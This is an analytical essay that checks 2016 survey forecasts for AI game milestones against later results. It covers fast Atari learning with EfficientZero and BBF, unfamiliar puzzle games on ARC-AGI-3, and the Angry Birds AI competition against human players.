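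Respondents given the fixed-years form put the chance at 10% by mid-2026, so they would have expected the milestone to be unmet today. The aggregate median, early 2034, is more than seven years away. Grace (2017) noted that the median respondent considered 16 or 28 of the survey's 32 tasks likely within ten years, depending on how the question was asked. Go with limited practice is one of the 12 tasks that account for the difference.

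## Learning a game in minutes: Atari after 20 minutes and unfamiliar games after ten

Two other milestones limited practice by time instead of by the number of games. The first was to "outperform human novices" on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge. The second was to play "a randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones" for less than ten minutes and then perform about as well as a novice. Respondents given the fixed-probability form expected the first milestone to have an even chance of being met by mid-2021, and the second by mid-2026.

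Researchers have come close to both milestones, but under easier conditions. In 2021, a program beat a professional tester at just over half of 26 Atari games, after nearly two hours of practice on each. In September 2026, a language model solved unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical successful human, but those games wait for the player to move.

### Twenty minutes in frames

At 60 frames per second, 20 minutes of play is 72,000 frames. Programs usually choose one action every four frames, so they make 18,000 decisions in that time. The standard test of fast learning, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 decisions. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) converts this to 111 minutes of play, more than five times the milestone's 20 minutes.

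Atari 100k also uses a different human standard, the professional tester's scores after about two hours of practice on each game. The milestone only requires beating novices, though the survey didn't define a novice or specify how long one could practise. Someone new to a game would usually score less than the tester, but the gap may be small in some games. The two researchers who tried Frostbite beat the tester's average within 20 minutes.

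Atari 100k therefore gives the program more practice than the survey question allows and compares it with a human player who may be too skilled. These differences partly cancel out, but nobody has measured by how much.

### How EfficientZero learns a game

DQN needed hundreds of hours partly because it learned only from points, which are often rare. A program can learn faster if it also learns to predict what the game will do next. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, took this approach with EfficientZero, a modified version of DeepMind's MuZero. It works as follows:

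1. One network turns the screen into a list of numbers, called a state.
2. Another takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and the points earned.
3. Two more networks propose actions and estimate how many points will follow from a state.
4. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search to look ahead, with the predicted states taking the place of the game's rules.
5. It plays an action that the search favours, stores what happened, and trains all the networks on the stored experience.

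To judge a sequence of k actions, the search adds the predicted points to the estimated value of the final state:

Q = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏvₖ

Here r is the points predicted at each step, v is the estimated value at the end, and γ is the discount factor.

MuZero already worked this way, but with two hours of play per game its median score was only 23% of the tester's. Ye and colleagues found three reasons for the low score and changed the program to address each.

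MuZero had too little information to learn how the game behaves. It corrected its predictions using only points, estimated values and choices of action, which amount to a few numbers per step. EfficientZero also turns the next screen into a state and compares it with the state it had predicted. A state contains at least several hundred numbers, so each step provides many more corrections. The researchers tested this by training another network to turn predicted states back into pictures. The pictures were recognisable only when EfficientZero had been trained with the comparison.

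MuZero also tries to predict exactly when it will gain or lose points. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who doesn't move will miss the ball, but hard to predict the frame on which the point will be lost. These timing errors add up over a long plan. EfficientZero instead predicts the total points over a sequence of actions.

The last problem was outdated experience. A program with only two hours of play has to keep learning from its earliest games, when it played badly. If it reached a good position in one of those games and then blundered, the record makes the position look worthless, even though the program would now play it well. EfficientZero therefore uses fewer of the recorded points the older the record is, and estimates the rest with a new search.

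Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn. The median score fell from 109% of the tester's to 84% without the correction for old experience, 55% without the prediction of total points, and 34% without the comparison of states.

### What two hours of practice achieved

EfficientZero beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games. A few examples show how uneven its play was.

| Game | Random play | Tester | EfficientZero | Human-normalised score |
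|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 414.1 | 1,432% |
| Q*bert | 163.9 | 13,455 | 13,782 | 102% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 21.8 | 74% |
| Frostbite | 65.2 | 4,335 | 296 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571 | 97 | 0.1% |

EfficientZero was far behind the tester in most of the games it lost, so weaker opponents would not add many wins. If novices scored half as much as the tester on the normalised scale, it would beat them in 15 games instead of 14, and if they scored a quarter as much, in 18. Weaker opponents would matter more in the games it already won, because its scores could fall further with less practice and still beat theirs. In eight of those 14 games, it scored at least twice as high as the tester.

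The milestone covers all Atari games, and the 26 in the test are easier than average. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried their program, BBF, on 29 other Atari games and found those significantly harder. To beat the tester in half of all 55 games, EfficientZero would have to do so in 14 of these 29, almost the same rate as on the easier 26.

Like DQN, BBF estimates how many points will follow from each action, without planning or building a model for looking ahead. It uses a much larger network than DQN and trains much more on the same experience, making eight learning updates for every decision, whereas DQN made one for every four decisions.

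So much repetition would normally make a network overfit to its early experience. BBF therefore resets its final layers to random values every 40,000 updates and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random values. It relearns from its stored play, which by then includes better-played games. After each reset, it first learns from rewards up to ten steps ahead, which is fast but inaccurate, and gradually shortens that range to three steps.

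After two hours of play per game, BBF's average over the middle half of its results exceeded the tester's level. Training took about six hours on one graphics processor, so a rich lab could afford far more computing. But as of 2023, no program had reached human level on all 26 games with that little play.

On both the standard 26 games and the 29 others, BBF roughly matched a DQN trained on 500 times as much play. That DQN beat the tester in nearly half of Atari games, so if the match in overall scores also holds game by game, BBF would do the same after two hours of play.

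*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improved the planning approach. The program estimates the value of an old position by averaging what its current search finds there, instead of relying on points recorded by older versions of itself. It outperformed DreamerV3, another program that learns a model of its surroundings, on 50 of 66 tasks, which included Atari games and simulated robots. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the best program on Atari 100k.

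### From two hours to 20 minutes

The result closest to the milestone's 20-minute limit comes from BBF's learning curve. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest comparing programs after as few as 20,000 decisions, or 22 minutes of play. They plot the average over all 26 games, so the curve doesn't show in how many games BBF would beat a novice at that point. By 50,000 decisions, or 56 minutes, a version of BBF that uses less computation had surpassed what many other recent programs achieved in the full two hours.

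Researchers had little reason to aim for 20 minutes, since the test everyone used allowed two hours. A lab aiming for it could make more updates per decision, use a larger network, or combine BBF's training with EfficientZero's planning. Large improvements were still possible in 2023, when BBF reached the tester's level on the 26 games with about a fifth as much play as its immediate predecessor. Getting from 111 minutes to 20 requires a reduction of similar size.

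A harder obstacle is that a program can't learn from events it has never seen. In Private Eye, EfficientZero scored almost nothing after two hours of play, and training repeatedly on the same 20 minutes of unsuccessful play would not show a program where the points are. But the milestone allows a program to fail in half of the games, and novices would also do badly in some of the games where it fails.

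Another option is to train a network on other Atari games first. A network that had already learned to recognise moving objects and avoid collisions could use its 20 minutes to learn what is new in the game. Such skills would probably not count as game-specific knowledge, because they apply to many games. But the organisers explicitly allowed training on other games only for the unfamiliar-game milestone, so some respondents may have assumed that the Atari system would start untrained, as DQN did.

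The milestone's wording rules out game-specific knowledge, such as how to build the igloo in Frostbite, which a language model could pick up from a guide in its training data. The model can still use general knowledge that a human novice also has, such as the fact that people drown in cold water. To use a language model for this milestone, a lab would have to remove manuals, walkthroughs and recordings of Atari games from the training data. EfficientZero and BBF avoid the problem because they learn each game from scratch.

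### Verdict on the 20-minute Atari milestone

On the strict reading, the milestone remains unmet, because no published result compares a program with novices across Atari games after 20 minutes. Forecasts from respondents given the fixed-probability form were clearly wrong, but those from respondents given the fixed-years form were not, because they put the chance by mid-2026 at only 40%.

On the lenient reading, it is slightly more likely than not that a leading lab could have met the wording by around 2024. BBF was near the tester's level in about half of the games after two hours, and a lab would have had a year, much more computing power and weaker opponents to make up for the shorter practice. That would be a few years after the 50% date of mid-2021, but close to the aggregate median of early 2023. This judgment is much less secure than the one for poker because it depends on how well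 novices play.

### Why an unfamiliar game requires transfer

Ten minutes at 60 frames per second allows only 9,000 decisions at the usual Atari rate of one every four frames. EfficientZero would spend most of them learning how the screen changes in response to its actions. A human novice already expects that walls block movement, that keys open doors, and that a shrinking bar is probably a bad sign. The unfamiliar-game milestone lets a system learn such expectations by training on other games, then tests whether it can apply what it learned to a game it hasn't played.

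Because the game is selected at random, developers can't prepare for it or pick one that suits their system. It might be a card game, a flight simulator or a three-dimensional shooter. A program that plays only Atari games couldn't play most of these at all, however quickly it learns Atari games.

The words "including difficult ones" add less difficulty than they seem to, because novices play difficult games badly. Someone who has played StarCraft II for ten minutes may still be working out how to build a base, and the system only has to play about as well as that person. Levermore's table labels the task "Win any random computer game", which is a much harder task.

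### ARC-AGI-3: puzzle games without instructions

The best evidence comes from 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI reasoning competitions, created to test how efficiently AI systems learn. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell, or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls or the aim, so the player has to discover what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there.

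The designers avoided anything a player could know from elsewhere, including words, numbers, pictures of familiar objects, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the rest of the set. As a check, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs.

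Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The foundation published 25 of the games, which have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent tested on them. It kept 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition.

The human results fit the survey's wording unusually well, because the players were novices and most played for less than ten minutes. Ten members of the public tried each game once, without training. Their median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and the median successful attempt lasted 8.1 minutes.

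The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people completed every level of each game it kept. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### How the scoring works

A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the number of moves as well as the number of levels completed. For each completed level,

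level score = (human moves / system's moves)²

with a maximum of 1.15. The human figure is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. If it is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. This penalises systems that try everything until something works.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from one for the first level to five for the fifth, so a system that matches the human figure on the first four levels and fails the last scores 10/15, or 67%. Being faster on the easy levels can't make up the difference, because the total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

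A score of 100% therefore means completing every level about as efficiently as the people who succeeded. That is well above the milestone's standard of novice-level play, since many novices failed.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. The table shows how scores changed over the following months. A harness, the software that connects a model to a game, controls what the model can remember from one move to the next.

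| Player | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at launch | Semi-private | ARC Prize's official one | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Public | ARC Prize's official one | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
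| Average human tester (OpenAI's estimate) | Public | None | 48% |

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly with the official harness because the model kept losing its memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 past screens. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, which almost tripled the score.

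GPT-6 Astra's results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, even at its lowest reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this was 34 points higher than its score at the highest setting in the Standard harness.

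TNW also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. That is a good reason not to treat the difference as progress between models. The higher figure is still the relevant one for the milestone, because the survey question was about what a system could do. A memory is a reasonable part of a system, since human players also remember their own plans.

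Even 62.7% is probably better than an average novice would score. OpenAI estimated that human testers scored 48%, though its own models were being compared with that estimate. The foundation also describes the semi-private games as significantly harder than the public ones, for both people and AI.

### How Astra learns a game

Astra and EfficientZero both build a model of the game and plan with it. EfficientZero stores its model in the weights of a network, which it adjusts over 100,000 decisions, whereas Astra writes down rules in its notes. The notes include the positions of objects, what each control does and which steps remain, in a shorthand that Astra invents for each game. Astra may need only one observation to add a rule, because it starts with a great deal of general knowledge about how objects and games behave.

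ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets a model write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It later added programs for combat and moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

At its highest reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once models understood how a game worked, they generally played about as efficiently as humans, although ARC Prize had expected them to need many more moves than people even in games they eventually solved.

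ARC-AGI-3 measures moves rather than minutes, so these results can't be compared directly with the ten-minute limit. But people typically solved a game in about eight minutes, so a player who moved at a human pace and needed half as many moves would usually finish in less than ten minutes.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. That is far more than the roughly $13 per attempt the foundation paid its human testers, but a rich lab could easily afford it.

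### What the puzzle games leave out

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar, but they are not a random sample of computer games. They are all turn-based puzzles on a small grid, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Many commercial games add chance, human opponents, three-dimensional scenes or controls that take practice. ARC Prize says the test has a narrow scope and does not represent the complexity of the real world.

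The games also allow unlimited thinking time. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that only actions in the game count towards the score, not time spent reasoning. The foundation chose this format to test reasoning rather than reflexes. In a racing game, by contrast, a player who thinks for several seconds before every turn will crash.

The survey limits "game time", so a lab could pause a single-player game while its model thinks without using up any of that time. A model could also write a small program to control the game at full speed, as Astra did for planning. Neither method has a published test on a range of unfamiliar real-time games, and pausing would not work against other people online.

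A randomly selected computer game could also be much harder than the foundation's games. The foundation removed or revised any game that fewer than two of ten people could finish, and it designed the games to take no more than about 20 minutes. This difference matters less than the lack of real-time play, because novices would also struggle with a harder game.

Finally, a lab could improve its score by training a model on thousands of similar puzzles. The milestone allows this, but success would then be weaker evidence that the model could learn a different kind of game. Such preparation can be narrow. In the foundation's example, a harness that researchers had built around three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

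### Commercial games

General-purpose models have also played commercial games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, beat the card game Slay the Spire, and solved the first stages of the puzzle game Baba Is You. Most of these results come from public streams or posts by people outside the company. They show that the model can handle ordinary commercial games, but not how it compares with a novice after ten minutes.

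A more relevant case is Slay the Spire 2, which came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ends. The researcher Ethan Mollick showed the model beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges. The model could not have learned from guides to this game, though it could have learned a lot from guides to the original. The game is also turn-based, and one success isn't enough to tell how often the model would fail.

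SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, covers more of what ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. It plays three-dimensional commercial games from the screen image, using a virtual keyboard and mouse, and can act in some games it never trained on. But DeepMind mainly tested whether it could carry out instructions, such as finding an object or gathering a resource, whereas a novice at an unfamiliar game has to work out what to do without being told.

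Somebody also chose each of these games, and people are more likely to show a model playing a game that suits it. A list of successes therefore can't replace a test on randomly chosen games.

### May the system read a guide?

The unfamiliar-game milestone limits only how long the system may play. Unlike the Atari task, it doesn't rule out game-specific knowledge. Taken literally, it would allow a model to read every guide to a game and watch thousands of hours of video before its ten minutes began.

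That would be an odd way to test whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game. The permission to train on other games suggests that the organisers did not want it to train on the selected one, and learning from recordings of a game is training on it. A person who had studied a game for months before playing it would hardly be a novice. The more natural reading is that the system may know about games in general, but not about this one.

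This is hard to arrange with language models, because their developers train them on much of the internet. A randomly chosen commercial game will usually have reviews, discussions or videos online. Even puzzles designed to be new can enter the training data. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for an older set of ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the puzzles.

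The semi-private results are more convincing than scores on the public games because testing on games the public has never seen avoids most of this problem. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which shows how easy it is to inflate those scores.

### Verdict on the unfamiliar-game milestone

On the strict reading, the milestone has not been met. No published test picks computer games at random, including difficult real-time ones, and compares a system's play after ten minutes with that of novices.

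On the lenient reading, the verdict is close. Astra's results came out only a few months after mid-2026, so under the survey's definition OpenAI could already do this for turn-based puzzles at the ten-year mark. A lab would then have had a year to extend that ability to faster, more complicated games, and it might have succeeded. The published evidence doesn't yet make that likely, because learning the rules of a puzzle is only part of what a novice does in the first ten minutes of a real-time game. One good experiment on newly made action games could change this verdict.

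The forecasts fare reasonably well either way, since neither group of respondents put the chance above 50% by mid-2026. The aggregate median is late 2028. Even that date might have looked too early in March 2026, when the best commercial model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, but by September it looked more likely to be too late.

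## Angry Birds: the task expected first

The Angry Birds milestone was to "play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players". The aggregate median forecast was mid-2019, the earliest for any game milestone. Respondents given the fixed-probability form put the chance at 50% by mid-2020 and 90% by mid-2022, and those given the fixed-years form put it at 90% by mid-2026. All of these dates have passed, and no program is known to have beaten the best players. Alexander found no other milestone in the 2016 survey that had missed its 90% date.

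In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs sheltering in and around structures of wood, ice and stone. To complete a level, the player must destroy every pig with the birds provided, usually two to five, which come in a fixed order. Some birds have special powers. A blue bird, for example, splits into three when the player taps the screen during its flight. Completing a level earns points for the damage done and for any birds left over.

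The milestone's wording comes from AIBirds, a contest for Angry Birds programs that began in 2012. Renz, Ge and colleagues give the contest's aim in almost the same words in *The angry birds AI competition*. Renz gives a slightly lower goal in *AIBIRDS*, which is to play "as good or better than" the best humans. The questionnaire mentioned the contest but described the game only as one where players "try to efficiently destroy 2D block towers with a catapult".

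### Why a simple game is hard to plan

A child can learn Angry Birds in a few minutes, but a program has trouble predicting what a shot will do, whereas in Go it can work out the exact position after any move. Programs in the AIBirds contest see only screenshots of the game and have no access to its physics, according to *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence*, so they have to guess how heavy or slippery each block is. Jochen Renz, who organised the contest, told The Leader that chess is clearly defined, but in Angry Birds "you have no idea what will happen" (*In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine*).

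The player chooses the angle and force of each shot and when to use the bird's power, so the number of possible shots is practically unlimited. Small differences in where a bird lands can change which way a tower falls. The player has only a few birds, so misjudging one shot can mean losing the level.

A shot may also pay off only later. In *AI Birds*, Wolter, Haase and Kirsch (2023) describe a contest level in which the blue bird has to break some ice to clear a path for the red bird two shots later. In between, the yellow bird has to hit the wood that holds back a round stone. The stone then rolls into boxes of TNT, and the explosion topples a row of pillars, which eventually destroys the bottom pig.

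In another level, the player has a blue bird followed by a yellow one. The yellow bird can smash through two wooden pillars and hit the pig. The blue bird can break only one pillar, which brings down stones that make the level impossible to finish. The player should therefore waste the blue bird. A program that chooses each shot by its immediate damage would instead fire the blue bird at a pillar.

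Learning by trial and error is slow in the contest's version of the game, which runs only at normal speed. A level can take three minutes, so a program can play about 480 levels a day on one copy of the game. The organisers' two practice sets contained only 42 levels, and the contest used new levels.

### How a program chooses a shot

Stephenson, Renz and colleagues (2018), in *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition*, describe the ten programs that entered that year. Most of them worked roughly like this:

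1. A vision module turns the screenshot into a list of objects, with their positions, sizes and materials.
2. The program picks possible targets, such as an exposed pig, a box of TNT or a block that supports others.
3. It calculates how to hit each target, usually with either a low, flat shot or a high arc.
4. It estimates what each shot would achieve.
5. It fires the most promising shot, waits for the blocks to settle and takes a new screenshot.

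The programs differed most in the fourth step. Six relied mainly on rules written by their designers. BamBirds, from the University of Bamberg, describes a level with statements such as "this ice supports that stone". Under one of its rules, it considers shooting the ice if the stone would then fall on a pig. The program rates how likely each shot is to work and lowers the rating if a later bird would be better suited. If it fails a level, it tries a different sequence next time.

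Rules fail when a level needs a trick their designers didn't foresee. Two other programs simulated their shots. IHSEV, from a French engineering school, builds a copy of the level in a physics engine and tries many angles and tap times. It can find unusual solutions, but its copy never matches the real game exactly, and the errors grow as more blocks collide. IHSEV outscored the eventual champion in both the quarter-final and the semi-final in 2016, then lost the final. The same thing happened in 2017. Wolter and colleagues blame the losses on the greater complexity of the later levels, and report a similar pattern with another simulation-based program in 2019.

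The remaining two programs used reinforcement learning. One, AngryBNU, trained a deep network on the original game's levels. Given two hours for each practice set, it scored 1.38 million points, slightly less than the organisers' basic program, which fires at a randomly chosen pig. It scored zero on the contest's new levels. Stephenson and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to the levels it had trained on.

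A later program, DQ-Birds, learned from about 115,000 game situations. Wolter and colleagues call it the best of the learning programs, but it solved only three of eight levels in the last round it entered, scoring 185,869 points against 290,020 for BamBirds and 405,260 for the best program. According to *Angry AI Birds* (2022), a blog post that reproduces the organisers' assessment, no program based on deep learning had yet reached a semi-final.

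### Humans against programs

After the main contest, the organisers invite conference attendees to play against the best programs. In 2017, each player had ten minutes to score as many points as possible in total on four new levels. The table combines results from Stephenson and colleagues with those from other accounts.

| Year | Winning program | Result against humans |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | Humans won |
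| 2013 | – | Half of the human players beat the best program |
| 2014 | Datalab | A third of the human players beat the best program |
| 2015 | Datalab | The winning program ranked among the top eighth of human players |
| 2016 | BamBirds | The winning program ranked among the top eighth of human players |
| 2017 | Eagle's Wing | 44 of 45 human players beat every program |
| 2018 | Eagle's Wing | No program outperformed humans |
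| 2019 | BamBirds | No program outperformed humans |

The organisers made the levels much harder in 2017 and included some that required creative solutions, which helps explain why that year's result looks like a collapse. The best program, PlanA+, solved three of the four levels and scored 73,540 points. Sebastian Rudolph of TU Dresden scored 178,290, more than twice as many.

For 2018 and 2019, the table relies on *Hi-Phy* (2021), a paper about a related test. *Hi-Phy* reports that humans had stayed ahead after every contest in the challenge. The University of Bamberg's *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!* announced the 2019 victory but also cautioned that beating human champions would "still take some time".

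Wolter and colleagues wrote in 2023 that programs had not defeated even average human players. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results for 2014 to 2016, when the best program did better than most of the people it faced, but it is consistent with the introduction of harder levels in 2017.

These contests also set a lower standard than the milestone. The human players were people who happened to be at an AI conference, and some may hardly have played the game before. A program that beat all of them might still lose to the best players in the world.

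### A controlled comparison

A contest level may test several skills at once, so a failure doesn't show which skill the program lacked. In *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* (2021), Xue, Pinto and colleagues therefore built separate levels for 15 kinds of physical problem, such as rolling an object into a pig or choosing the block of the right weight. They designed 75 templates and generated 100 levels from each by moving objects around and adding distractions.

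To remove differences in aim, the researchers showed the human players where each bird would fly and gave the programs a tool for planning trajectories. The players were unpaid volunteers with little experience of Angry Birds. They solved almost every level within five attempts, averaging 1.86 attempts and 24 seconds of thought per level.

On new levels from templates they had trained on, the learning programs solved about 33% when given a list of objects and about 24% when given a picture. Three programs that had formerly won the contest, all based mainly on hand-written rules, solved only about 15%. On levels from new templates that involved the same physical rule, the learning programs solved between 9% and 14%, and the former champions solved almost twice as many. The milestone requires playing new levels, so the test with new templates is more relevant.

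Xue and colleagues summarised performance on unfamiliar templates in a score modelled on IQ. For each kind of problem, they measured how far a program's pass rate was from the human average, in units of the standard deviation among the human players. If Z is the average of these gaps, then

Phy-Q = 100 + 100 × Z / |Z of a program that fires at random|

An average human therefore scores 100 and random play scores 0. The score leaves out the two easiest kinds of problem, which a program can solve by firing straight at the pigs. Random play was about 7.4 standard deviations below the human average, so each standard deviation is about 13.6 points. BamBirds scored highest of any program, at 14, about 6.3 standard deviations below the human average. The human players were not experienced.

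The programs ranked in the same order on Phy-Q as on levels from the 2021 contest, of which BamBirds solved 27%. That makes it less likely that Phy-Q's specially designed levels caused the poor results. But the study tested programs available in 2021, with only modest training, so it can't show what a large lab could have achieved.

### The position since 2021

The Bamberg team lost the 2021 final to a modified copy of its own program. According to the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds are vice champions*, Daniel Lutalo of the Australian National University had found a weakness in the published code and fixed it. Wolter and colleagues add that his copy explored more. The two programs had finished in the opposite order one round earlier, so the final is weak evidence of which was better.

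The 2023 paper is the latest clear assessment of Angry Birds programs against people. It is unclear whether the organisers have held the contest since then. As of October 2026, no specialised program or general-purpose model is known to have beaten strong human players. Researchers still use the game for other purposes, such as the 2025 LLMs4PCG contest, in which entrants tried to get language models to design levels rather than play them.

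A general-purpose model like GPT-6 Astra may have a better chance than the older programs because it has succeeded at unfamiliar puzzle games. Outside the contest, Angry Birds also lets the player think for as long as necessary between shots. But a collapsing tower is more complex and harder to predict than the puzzle games' responses to each action. Only a direct test would show how much this difference matters.

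### Did the large labs just not try?

Levermore thought the forecast missed mainly because no lab had seriously attempted the task. A reader of Grace's post on the Atari milestone had suggested something similar in 2020, and wondered how a program like Agent57 or MuZero would do if a lab trained it on Angry Birds.

The contest's entrants had far fewer resources than DeepMind. Students developed much of BamBirds through projects and theses. In 2017, the organisers had to double the memory of the contest computers to eight gigabytes so that AngryBNU could run. The learning programs in the Phy-Q study also had little practice. Based on the researchers' description of the training, a program practising on one template could have played at most about 1,600 times, whereas DeepMind's MEME used up to 390 million frames of play on each Atari game.

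Several practical obstacles had also shrunk by 2021. Xue and colleagues offered software that runs Science Birds, a free copy of the game, at up to 50 times normal speed. In a separate paper, *Science Birds Novelty*, Xue, Pinto and colleagues added a generator that can produce unlimited training levels. A large lab could have built similar tools earlier.

The milestone's wording also allows help that the contest forbids, because it doesn't require the game's physics to be hidden. Science Birds produces the same result every time a player repeats a shot, so a program could test shots in an exact copy of the level before playing. If a shot takes 40 seconds to play out, it would take 0.8 seconds at 50 times normal speed, and a lab running 1,000 copies at once could test 1,000 shots in that time. The program could then plan the next shot by continuing from the best results, much as AlphaGo looks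 ahead in Go.

A well-funded lab could probably have beaten the best players that way by 2020, if those players had also played on Science Birds. But this reading is generous, because the questionnaire referred respondents to AIBirds, a contest whose main challenge is predicting physical events without knowing the exact physics.

### Or is the game harder than it looks?

There are good reasons to think the task was difficult under the contest's conditions. More than 60 teams had entered by 2021, using rules, simulation, planning and several kinds of machine learning. A special event that year attracted entries from the Palo Alto Research Center and a team that included ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

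That event tested whether programs could cope when the game changed without warning. BamBirds scored highest of the six entrants when new kinds of objects appeared. But when the organisers recoloured the pigs or made red birds fly faster, it earned only 40% as many points as the leader. It followed rules that depended on the game behaving as its designers expected.

The programs also struggled to plan ahead. In one 2017 level, the first shot had to knock out some wooden supports so that the stones above would fall and expose a pig to the second shot. Stephenson and colleagues say people could easily see this solution, yet none of the ten programs solved the level. Wolter and colleagues think the deeper problem is that programs can't detect when they have misunderstood a level and try a different approach.

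None of this shows that a large lab would have failed at the task. Earlier StarCraft programs had lost to good amateurs for years before DeepMind built AlphaStar. Small teams' difficulty with Angry Birds is evidence that the task is hard, but we can't tell from it how much money and computing power would have helped.

### Did respondents know the contest?

Respondents, who answered quickly and didn't choose the milestones, may have known too little about Angry Birds. The game looks easier than many of the Atari games DQN had already mastered, and the questionnaire's one-sentence description didn't mention hidden physics or the need to plan several shots ahead.

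People closer to the contest were at first more cautious. In early 2018, Stephenson and colleagues called the survey's three-year forecast a "severe underestimation" of the challenge. But in July 2019, Renz, Ge and colleagues asked in *AI meets Angry Birds* whether AI might surpass humans that year.

Knowing the contest's history might not have helped respondents much either. By the time of the survey, the share of human players who could beat the best program had fallen from a half to a third, and then to about an eighth. Someone who extended that trend would have expected programs to beat every participant within a few years, even if beating the world's best players took longer. The levels were harder in 2017, but respondents had already made their forecasts by then.

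### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would be for a well-funded lab to spend a year developing an Angry Birds system under the contest's rules, training it on as many levels as the lab liked, and then test it on new levels against leading human players. An easy win would suggest that the lack of earlier success was due to too little effort, while a loss despite heavy training would make physical reasoning the more likely obstacle. To judge the original forecast, the lab would also have to use methods available around 2020, because success with a 2026 model wouldn't show that the task had been feasible six years earlier.

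A different experiment could test whether respondents knew too little about the task. Researchers could ask two groups of machine learning experts to predict when AI will reach a similar milestone, after giving only one group the contest results and some levels to play. If that group predicted much later dates, unfamiliarity would be a plausible explanation for the 2016 forecast.

The forecast may have affected how hard people tried. Grace noted in 2020 that the contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better. That encouragement should have brought success sooner, so it is slightly more surprising that the forecast was missed. But the encouragement reached people already interested in the contest, and there is no sign that it persuaded a leading lab to take part.

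### Verdict

On the strict reading, the milestone has not been met, and the forecast was too early in both forms of the question. Respondents gave the milestone a 90% chance of being met by mid-2026, so this miss will worsen their score more than any other game milestone.

Under the lenient reading, which is disputed, a lab could use an exact copy of the game to test its shots. In that case the task was probably feasible by 2020, and the forecast was about right. If the program instead had to work from screenshots without access to the physics, as in the contest, the published results are too weak to show that a lab could have succeeded within a year. This stricter reading is closer to what the questionnaire described, so the milestone should not count as met without better evidence.

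## Scoring the seven forecasts under strict and lenient readings

No leading lab appears to have tried seriously to beat people at Angry Birds, so nobody knows whether one could have. This makes the forecast hard to score, because respondents predicted what labs would be able to do, whether or not they chose to do it. The scores for the forecasts depend heavily on how one counts tasks that labs haven't seriously tried.

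The survey's definition of "feasible" also lets a success count for a date up to a year earlier. If a lab beats the best StarCraft II players from video in March 2027, the task will count as feasible in mid-2026, because the lab will have needed less than a year from then. The ten-year forecasts therefore can't get a final score until mid-2027.

### From "feasible" to "publicly achieved"

Levermore counted a task as feasible by a forecast date if a lab had achieved and disclosed it no later than one year after that date. He checked in February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey, so the one-year allowance meant comparing the results with what respondents had expected after 5.5 years. The extra year made no difference for the games, because no lab reached a game milestone for the first time during it.

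His test needs little guesswork about what labs could do. He knew it probably undercounts, but did not try to correct for this.

One of Levermore's readers objected that the test is too harsh on untried tasks, since the survey told respondents to ignore whether labs would choose to do them. The reader thought Angry Birds seemed achievable and suspected that nobody had tried it lately. Levermore agreed that this was a weakness of both his analysis and the survey. His rough guess was that if the top labs had attempted four tasks a year earlier (Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes, Go with limited practice and folding laundry), there was a 40–50% chance that they would have achieved two.

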